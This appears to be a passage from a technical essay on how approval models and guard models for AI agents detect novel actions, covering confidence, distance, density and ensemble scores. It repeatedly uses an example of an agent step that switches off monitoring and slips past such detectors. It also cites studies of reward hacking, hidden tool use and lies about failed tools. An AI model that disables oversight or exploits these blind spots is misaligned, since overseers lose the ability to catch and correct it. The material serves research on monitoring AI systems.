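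4. In that last region, each logit has the form $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\!\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless the two largest values of $v_k\!\cdot x$ are exactly equal, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

Softmax turns a growing gap into growing certainty. If the two logits are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+e^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}},$$

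which is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. No new evidence has come in along the way. The network is extending a trend that it learned from nearby data.

Suppose the hospital's approval model takes the number of records in a transfer as an input. The training data contain transfers of up to 100 records, and the director approved the larger ones more often because most of them were routine backups. If the gap in favour of approval is 0.02 per record, it is 2 at 100 records, and the model's confidence in approval is 88%. At 1,000 records the gap is 20, and the predicted chance of refusal is about one in 500 million.

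Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. Dividing by 10 only moves the problem to larger $\alpha$, since the model's confidence still reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

Hein and colleagues infer that no method that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. That is right for softmax probability and entropy, but whether the maximum logit and the energy can identify them depends on the direction in which the inputs move away from the training data. With logits of $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the maximum logit rises and the energy falls as $\alpha$ grows, so the most distant inputs look the most familiar. With logits of $-\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, the softmax confidence is the same, but at $\alpha = 10$ the maximum logit is −10 and the energy is about 10, so the input looks clearly unfamiliar on both scores. In the hospital, whether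 these scores can
 detect unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on whether the gap widens because the "approve" logit rises or because the "reject" logit falls. The training loss depends only on the gap, so it does not determine which happens.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network was 99.9% confident, which was always possible. For networks trained on four collections of images, the median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because their pixel values have a fixed range, and the scaled images usually fell outside that range. But after the researchers forced the values back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

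Whether confidence rises far from the training data depends on the classifier's architecture. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the logits shrinks rapidly with distance from that example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero and the probabilities are nearly equal. Replacing ReLUs with smoother units may not be enough to stop confidence from rising. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested a network of GELUs, a smooth alternative, and its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side.

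### Normalized networks and reward models

Approval models built on language models differ from these classifiers in two ways. Their input is text, which consists of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so it has no direct equivalent of multiplying an input by ten. They also normalize their internal activations, rescaling them to a standard size at many points.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalization in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without it, some training sets make the network's expected output grow without limit as inputs move away from the data. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the data. In small experiments with networks of ordinary width, those without normalization continued the trend at the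 edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off.

A network with bounded outputs can still be very confident, since a gap of only 10 between two logits gives a probability of 0.99995. The theoretical bound also grows with the number of training examples, so it can be very loose. It depends on how training selects the weights, because a normalized network can also have weights that, as Ziomek and colleagues prove, fit the training data perfectly but give unbounded outputs elsewhere.

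A reward model's score is a linear function of the language model's internal representation of the text, so the score can grow without limit if the size of that representation can. Training also encourages wide gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry loss falls from 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points to 0.007 at 5 points and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero, so a model can always reduce its loss by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls this a common failure, in which the predicted preference probabilities converge to 1, and adds a loss term to restrain it.

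*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration step to make reward scores correspond to real probabilities before anyone uses them as a safety gate. But a designer has to fit the calibration to actions with known verdicts, and it may not be accurate for actions unlike those.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the energy score on a reward model that compared pairs of English summaries. For a prompt with two responses scored $r_0$ and $r_1$, the score becomes

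$$-\ln\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right).$$

The novel inputs were the texts translated into French, Spanish and German. The reward model picked the preferred summary 72% of the time in English and 66% when the summaries were in another language.

| What was translated | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC of energy score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | 0.63 | 72% |
| Responses only | 66% | 0.73 | 71% |
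| Both | 64% | 0.77 | 60% |

A detector threshold that accepts 95% of English inputs would therefore also accept most foreign-language ones. One reason may be that the energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain.

Confidence can grow far from the training data, as the ReLU argument shows, but many distant inputs do not make it grow. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced increasing numbers of words. With light scrambling of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model was overconfident. As the scrambling became heavy, confidence also fell sharply and matched accuracy better than it did on ordinary English.

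The way reward models express confidence probably contributed to this. Their confidence comes from the gap between the scores of two responses, and two pieces of gibberish may well get similar scores. An approval model that compares a strange action with doing nothing is judging only one strange item, so designers should not count on its confidence falling in the same way. The result also comes from only one reward model, from 2023, and translated or scrambled text is unlike the novel actions an agent might propose.

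### Confident labels for novel inputs

Confidence scores can also miss novel inputs that are not far from the training data. The networks that Li and colleagues tested gave confident labels to many novel images and were unsure about ambiguous familiar photographs.

In a small demonstration, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified many dogs as trucks, because the features that distinguished trucks from cars happened to fit dogs too. Its confidence scores for these dogs had the same spread as its scores for real trucks, so any threshold that rejected the dogs would have rejected the trucks as well.

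The same problem arises with the hospital's monitoring software. If an approval model relies only on whether a step is reversible and logged, it gives the step that switches off monitoring the same logits as any routine step. Softmax probability, entropy, maximum logit and energy are all functions of the logits, so all four score the step as familiar.

Larger tests gave similar results. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three collections of novel images. The classifiers had been built to sort photographs from ImageNet into its 1,000 categories. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for each of the other three scores. On the novel images most similar to ImageNet, FPR@95 was 83–86% for a small network and 45–56% for a very large one trained on internet-scale data. Scale evidently helps, but even the large network accepted about half of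 these images as familiar.

Another test used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96% of the time on the kind of text it was trained on. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, the four scores accepted 95–96% of pairs based on image captions and 83–88% of inputs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

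These acceptance rates show that confidence is a poor test of novelty, but they do not measure how many of the accepted predictions were wrong. The caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of them correctly, in which case flagging them all would have been wasteful. The same could be true of an approval model's verdicts on novel actions.

### Where confidence scores work

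The best evidence for confidence scores comes from judging them by the errors they catch. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on image classifiers trained on four collections. They grouped the novel images into near, middle and far according to how much they differed from the training images. The leading scores changed with the task:

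| Task | Convolutional networks | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors on familiar images | scores based on softmax probabilities | scores based on softmax probabilities |
| Near novelty | energy and maximum logit | no single type |
| Far novelty | mostly scores based on internal features | mostly scores that measure what the usual features leave unexplained |

Simple confidence was among the best methods for catching errors on familiar kinds of input. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found the same on smaller networks, with AUROCs for catching errors of 0.93 on small photographs and 0.82 on film reviews. An approval model makes many of its mistakes on borderline cases of a familiar kind, and a low softmax probability in those cases is a good reason to query the overseer.

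Confidence scores mostly lost their lead on distant images, which fits the ReLU argument. This also makes it hard for a designer to choose a score in advance, because nobody knows how novel an agent's next strange action will be. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier built a predictor that uses the geometry of a network's internal features to select promising scores, without any novel examples. It worked well when transferred from one convolutional network to another, but for ImageNet models and vision transformers it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

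Newer scores still rely on real patterns in the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that novel images often produce flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. Its score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the highest logit and the rest. For an approval model with only two verdicts, LogitGap is the difference between the two logits, so it ranks actions exactly as softmax confidence does.

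Some reported failures also come from errors in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark in which one of the supposedly novel classes was in the training data. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as compatible with the argument of Li and colleagues, whose results come from other benchmarks.

### Training on outliers

A network can also learn to be unsure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second collection of data, made up of inputs that do not belong to the task, and trained the classifier to spread its probability evenly over them. The loss is

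$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on familiar inputs. The second penalizes confidence on outliers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With two verdicts, an outlier adds a minimum of 0.69 to the second term, when the model gives each verdict a probability of one half. It adds 2.31 if the model is 99% confident in either verdict.

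Training with outliers raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.89 to 0.98 on a ten-class image task and from 0.62 to 0.89 on film-review sentiment. The networks also detected kinds of outlier that were absent from training. For example, a classifier of house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could flag emojis and letters. The training outliers had to be realistic and varied, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else.

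Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy scores, training networks to keep the energy of familiar inputs below one margin and that of outliers above another. This reduced average FPR@95 on the ten-class task to 3.3%, from 33% for the energy score without this training.

Hein and colleagues used noise more aggressively. They searched around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and penalized confidence there. On the ten-class task, the network's average confidence on such worst-case noise fell from 100% to 11%, close to the 10% that even guessing would give. But the network was no better than before at detecting photographs of other everyday objects. Because it was still a ReLU network, they could also push its confidence to 99.9% by scaling noise far enough.

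Researchers disagree about how much this training reduces accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ to keep the loss of accuracy on familiar images negligible. Li and colleagues used the same weight for a ten-class network and found that accuracy fell on familiar images, and fell by more than 10% on mildly changed ones, such as blurred photographs or pictures of the same objects from other collections. Training a network to be unsure about everything outside its training data apparently also makes it worse at inputs it could otherwise have handled. An approval model trained this way would give more wrong verdicts or make more needless queries whenever the agent's routine work changed slightly.

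The choice of outliers matters as much as the method. Li and colleagues also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for novel inputs that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that the technique does not solve cases where the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle.

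An agent's actions can have both problems. Routine work on the hospital's computers involves thousands of commands, and a command that switches off monitoring may look much like them. Using random text or commands from unrelated systems as outliers would teach the model nothing about monitoring. A designer who thought of including examples that disable monitoring could ask the director to judge them and add the verdicts to the training data, which would be better than training the model to be unsure about them.

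## Distance and density scores, and novel inputs that look familiar

Confidence scores measure how unsure a model is between the known verdicts, so they can miss an action of an unknown kind. Other detectors ignore the verdict and measure how far an action is from the training data, or how probable it is under the distribution of that data. Both measures catch some novelty that confidence scores miss, but both depend on how the detector represents the action. If the representation leaves out the monitoring software, an action that switches off that software looks routine.

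### Distance in a network's features

Before a trained network computes a verdict, it turns the input into a list of numbers called features. A detector can compare these with the features of the training data. Ordinary straight-line distance treats all directions alike, while Mahalanobis distance allows for how much the training data vary in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

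Here $h(x)$ is the input's features, $\mu$ is the average of the training features, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose one feature is the number of records an action touches and another is its running time, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the hospital's past data they rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For an action with features $(a,b)$, the formula becomes

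$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.8\,ab + b^2}{0.19}.$$

| Action | Features | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Familiar actions at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, slow backup | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 12% |
| Fairly large, unusually fast copy | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.005% |

The copy has a smaller straight-line distance to the average action, but it breaks the pattern that large jobs take longer. The last column assumes that the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With two features, the share of familiar actions beyond distance $D$ is then $e^{-D^2/2}$, so a designer who tolerates false alarms on 1% of familiar actions would set the threshold at 3.03 and flag the copy. For a classifier, the usual version computes a separate mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. An approval model would have one mean for approved actions and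 one for rejected actions.

Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to features that hardly varied in training. Suppose a third feature is 1 if the action disables the monitoring software (M) and 0 otherwise. It was 0 throughout the training data, so its variance is zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Designers make $\Sigma$ invertible by adding a small number, say 0.01, to every variance. Disabling the monitoring software then adds $1^2/0.01 = 100$ to the squared distance, and the detector flags the action. But if the network has shrunk the feature from 1 to 0.05, disabling the software adds only 0.25, and if the network has dropped the feature, it adds nothing.

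### How a novel action comes to look familiar

Ordinary training can remove M in this way:

1. In the director's records, R (reversible) and L (logged) predict every verdict, and M is always 0.
2. Each training example changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Because M is always 0, no example changes the weights on M. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, then erases them.
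3. The network therefore gives the monitoring step $x$ the same features as a routine, approved update $x'$, so $h(x) = h(x')$.
4. A detector calculates its score $s$ from the features alone, so $s(h(x)) = s(h(x'))$ whatever formula it uses.

A better distance formula can't fix this, because the information is lost before the detector runs. Without weight decay, the weights on M keep their random starting values, so any information about M in the features is there by chance.

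An approval model built on a language model probably starts with features that represent monitoring software. Training it on the director's verdicts does nothing to keep those features in its last layer, although they may survive. We can't tell whether they did from the model's accuracy on familiar actions.

Li and colleagues produced the same effect with photographs. They trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had needed features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and almost any such feature also applies to dogs.

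Well-trained classifiers tend towards an extreme form of this called neural collapse, in which the features of each class bunch around a single point. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved novelty detection but made the network worse at generalizing. Tight clusters leave more empty space where a novel input would stand out, but they don't help detect one that lands inside a cluster.

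### Missing features and irrelevant features

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from missing features, Li and colleagues took networks built for ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and novel images. This gave the oracle an advantage over real detectors, which have no examples of the novelty they have to find. They defined irreducible error as the oracle's error on fresh images, measured as 1 minus its AUROC. For the largest network, this error was still more than 5% on the novel images most similar to ImageNet, and it fell only slowly as models grew.

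"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle was linear and a more flexible detector might have found more. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied small rewordings that reversed a reward model's preference without changing the meaning. On a set of safety comparisons, a small network trained to recognise these rewordings from the reward model's averaged features did little better than chance. A similar network recognised nearly all of them when it was given the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features as a much longer list of mostly zero values. So the reward model held the necessary information in a form that the first detector could not use. But both detectors were trained on examples of such rewordings, and a designer has no examples of an action nobody has thought of.

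Even when the features contain the difference, variation in irrelevant features can hide it from a distance score. Suppose a novel action differs from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.97. With 1,000 independent features, the squared distance averages 1,000 for familiar actions and varies by about 45 from one to the next. The novel action's difference adds only 9, so the AUROC falls to 0.56.

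Li and colleagues measured this loss by computing Mahalanobis distance from only the combinations of features that worked best for a given set of novel images. The AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a common type of image network, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But the best combinations differed between novel datasets. Choosing the best 32 for one set of novel objects made the same network worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

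Researchers have tried to select useful features without seeing any novel data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the training features varied most, which broadly improved detection for convolutional networks. Vision transformers did better with a separate filter for each predicted class. They also report that Mahalanobis distance was unstable at the scale of ImageNet until later work normalized the features. These repairs remove noise, but keeping only the directions that vary most would also remove M, which didn't vary at all in the director's records. ViM instead measures what lies outside the main directions and combines that with the logits. In Li and colleagues' tests, it did not consistently beat plain Mahalanobis distance or softmax confidence.

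### Why a probable input can still be novel

A generative model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of its training inputs, usually to produce more of them. A designer could train one on past actions and have the approval model abstain whenever a new action has low density. This approach doesn't rely on features learned for predicting verdicts, so one might expect it to keep M.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that density scores can fail badly. The researchers trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured how many bits it needed to encode each colour value in other pictures. Fewer bits mean a higher density. The model needed 3.46 bits for new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Each picture has 3,072 colour values,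 so the model gave a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph of the familiar kind.

The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets and in three types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely. This is partly because data that vary less than the training data can sit near the middle of the learned distribution, where the density is highest. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the failure as most common when the novel data are simpler than the training data. A one-line command that stops the hospital's monitoring service is simpler than most maintenance scripts, so a generative model could easily assign it a higher probability than routine work.

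Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model answers the wrong question. What matters is the probability that an input is novel, given what it looks like. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}\times\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})}.$$

A density model estimates only $p(x\mid\text{familiar})$. Suppose that 1% of the agent's proposals are of a novel kind. One command makes up 1 in 10,000 familiar proposals and 1 in 10,000 novel ones, so when the agent proposes it, the chance that the proposal is novel is 1%. Another command makes up 1 in 1,000 familiar proposals but half of all novel ones, so the chance is about 83%. A density detector would flag the first command before the second. To do better, the designer would have to know what novel actions look like.

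Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If past transfers were spread evenly between 1 and 100 records, the density at 1 is the same as the density at 100. On a logarithmic scale, the density at 100 is a hundred times the density at 1, although the data are the same.

Because the two questions differ, a better density model can be a worse detector. In Li and colleagues' simplest example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model, centred on 0, separates them with an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because it scores inputs as more novel the further right they are. If the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, this model's AUROC would be 0.08.

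They found the same conflict in trained networks. Mahalanobis distance amounts to fitting a Gaussian density to the features of each class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted ImageNet's features less and less well but got steadily better at detecting novel images similar to ImageNet's. In a family of generative models trained on faces, detection of other kinds of photograph eventually declined as the fit to faces improved. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, detected wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed to detect textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions even though it hadn't been trained on textures.

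One reply is that likelihood works if the detector checks whether it is typical of training data, not only whether it is low. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every random draw lies about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares an input's likelihood with the normal range for training data and treats unusually high values as suspicious too. This test detected the novel data in several cases where plain likelihood had failed. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same distinction between high density and typicality, and concludes from the success of its own test that the earlier failures need not mean the generative models were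 badly calibrated.

Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on what the designer measures. The centre of the Gaussian is extremely atypical in its distance from the origin, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is perfectly typical. The typicality test has still had successes on images, but the designer must again guess which property will reveal the novelty. A command to disable monitoring would pass the test if its likelihood happened to match that of ordinary commands.

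### Tests on reward models and safety classifiers

Mahalanobis distance has had some success in reward models with specially trained features. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They trained the reward model with an information bottleneck, which favors features that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the text. In this compressed space, reward-hacked responses lay far from those the language model produced before it was trained against the reward model. This held for four language models and fifteen datasets. In a comparison on one dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, while straight-line distance and the angle between feature vectors did not.

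In a standard reward model, however, Miao and colleagues found that outliers were scattered and did not reliably indicate reward hacking. They also relied on GPT-4 to identify hacked responses by known signs, such as excessive caution and repetition, so their results are weak evidence about unforeseen kinds of hacking. The bottleneck might even make the hospital's problem worse, because M gave the network no information about the director's past verdicts, and the bottleneck trains the network to discard such information.

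The best distance also varies between models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compared three distances on sparse features from language models. Mahalanobis distance did worse than two simpler ones on every model with at least eight billion parameters except Gemma, where it did best.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe and so closely resemble approval models. The training data of existing guard models may already include any failure a researcher can think of, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, and tested whether the guards could catch those seven. They added two novelty detectors: Mahalanobis distance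 in the guard's features, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average under a language model. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by a guard with nine billion parameters, for four of the seven kinds and on average.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
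|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that evade safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven novel kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

Adding a novelty detector improves the guard and takes little compute. In another family of models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and a detector matched or beat a guard about twenty times its size that had no detector. But the detectors helped least where the guard was weakest. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few strange words about a failed tool hardly change it. A single dangerous command in a long maintenance plan would be just as hard to spot.

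When Feng and colleagues plotted the guard's features, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Extreme flattery and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, and Mahalanobis distance improved their detection relatively little. The researchers explain that a model's features can "collapse distinctions that are not relevant within the model's training set", as M's do in the hospital.

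The same detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but only 1.8% of the conversations that contained insecure code. The guard's features changed far more with the language than with a difference that mattered for safety. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations caught. An overseer could avoid many needless queries this way, but harmful requests in Swahili would also look more familiar, and the guard would have to detect them without the detector's help.

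### Broader training and an "anything else" class

Models trained on broader data generally have more features for detecting novelty. Li and colleagues compared 54 image classifiers and found that improvements in novelty detection closely tracked accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had been pretrained on a collection that included the supposedly novel classes, and their detection scores jumped although their accuracy hardly changed. Broad pretraining therefore helps partly because fewer inputs are truly new to the model.

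For an approval model, this kind of familiarity is not enough. Feng and colleagues note that their seven kinds of misbehaviour were not all new to the language models underlying the guards, but the guards had not learned to treat them as unsafe. Adding more kinds of misbehaviour to the training data helped unevenly. The researchers trained one guard on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh. They compared its results with the combined catches of six guards that had each trained on one extra kind. The single guard did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the results were similar on most of the others.

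A designer can also give the model a third verdict, "anything else", and train it on examples of strange actions. This corrects the mismatch, since the model learns to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix, but only if the examples resemble the novelties that will appear later. Their network, trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", failed to flag hamsters and mice because they didn't resemble those examples. They think the condition is often unrealistic, because a deployed model encounters different novelties each time.

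## Disagreement between several approval models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The designer trains several approval models on the overseer's past verdicts, and the system abstains when they disagree. This can flag a strange action without any examples of strange actions to learn from. Each model is one of the many rules that fit the verdicts so far, so the ensemble is a practical stand-in for a version space. But it lacks enumeration's guarantee because it includes perhaps five of those rules instead of all of them.

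### Turning disagreement into a score

Models trained in exactly the same way would be identical, so the designer has to make them differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes the usual ways of doing this. The models can start from different random weights or train on different random samples of the data. To save computation, they can share one large language model and differ only in a small network on top of it, called a head.

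Suppose $K$ members give an action the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The ensemble's score is their mean, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

The mean-minus-deviation rule scores an action as $\bar r - \beta u$, where $\beta$ is the weight given to disagreement. The table shows this score for two actions in the hospital, with $\beta = 1$.

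| Action | Scores of five members | Mean | Deviation | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a backup server | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| Change settings on a new make of scanner | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.15 | −0.15 |

If the agent requires a score of at least 1, it restarts the server and leaves the scanner alone. This rule is useful when nobody is available to answer questions. When the director is available, the rule loses information, because it gives the same low score to an action that all the members rate low and to one on which their ratings differ. An approval model that can abstain should test the deviation separately and query the director when it is high.

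The members' scores also need a common zero. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so two members could agree about every comparison while one scored every action 10 points higher than the other. The deviation between their scores would then be large for every action. *RewardUQ* describes the usual remedy, a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which centres the scores on zero.

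### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble can distinguish a request that is a toss-up from one that the training data leave open, which a single model's confidence score cannot do. Let $p_k$ be the probability of approval according to member $k$, let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities, and let $H(p)$ be the entropy of a prediction $p$. Li and colleagues give the standard decomposition, which for an ensemble is

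$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{irreducible}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The irreducible part, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty of the members. For an approval model, this is label uncertainty. The epistemic part $I$ is the remainder, and it is zero when all members give the same probability.

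| Action | Two members' predictions | Total | Irreducible | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request to delete duplicate scans | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |
| Copy files by an unlogged route | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Switch off monitoring during an update | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two actions have nearly the same total uncertainty, but only a query about the second, the unlogged route, would teach the models much, because one answer would show which member is wrong. An answer about the vague request would hardly change a well-founded estimate of 55%. The third action has almost no uncertainty of either kind. Both members judge the step only by whether it is reversible and logged, and because they share this error, measuring their disagreement does not reveal it.

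### The first tests on language reward models

In the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, asking people about the comparisons on which the models in an ensemble disagreed made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. Gleave and Irving (2022) later tried the same approach on language in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using reward models that judged summaries of Reddit posts.

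Each member of the ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model. Each copy received a new, randomly initialised final layer and then trained on a random half of the human comparisons. To choose a question, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. It repeated this until it had 4,096 answers. Reward models trained on these answers were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, or the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest, also failed to beat random choice.

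The choice of questions could have failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so Gleave and Irving tested the estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. Since they knew the true probability for every comparison, they could measure each ensemble's error and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, with preferences predicted at 70% confidence proving right about 70% of the time, so good calibration on average is weak evidence that a model can identify which of its own predictions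 are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. A reward model trained on limited human data benefits from staying close to its pretrained starting point, but this also keeps the members close to one another. Gleave and Irving studied only one task and chose comparisons from a fixed pool, which may have contained few especially informative ones.

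A robotics test weakly supports their explanation. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble of five heads that predicted a robot's motion from one shared internal state. Replacing the heads with five complete models, each trained from its own random start, brought the spread of predictions about twice as close to the size of the actual errors. But the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and a comparison at equal size was too small to determine whether sharing the internal state had caused the mismatch.

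### Different pretraining and the same mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether separate pretraining would help. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They trained each model on human preferences five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

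The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when used for best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different candidates more than half the time.

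The researchers then combined five models at a time and had each ensemble choose among candidate summaries. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those from the original language model:

| What chose the summary | Share judged better than the original model's |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

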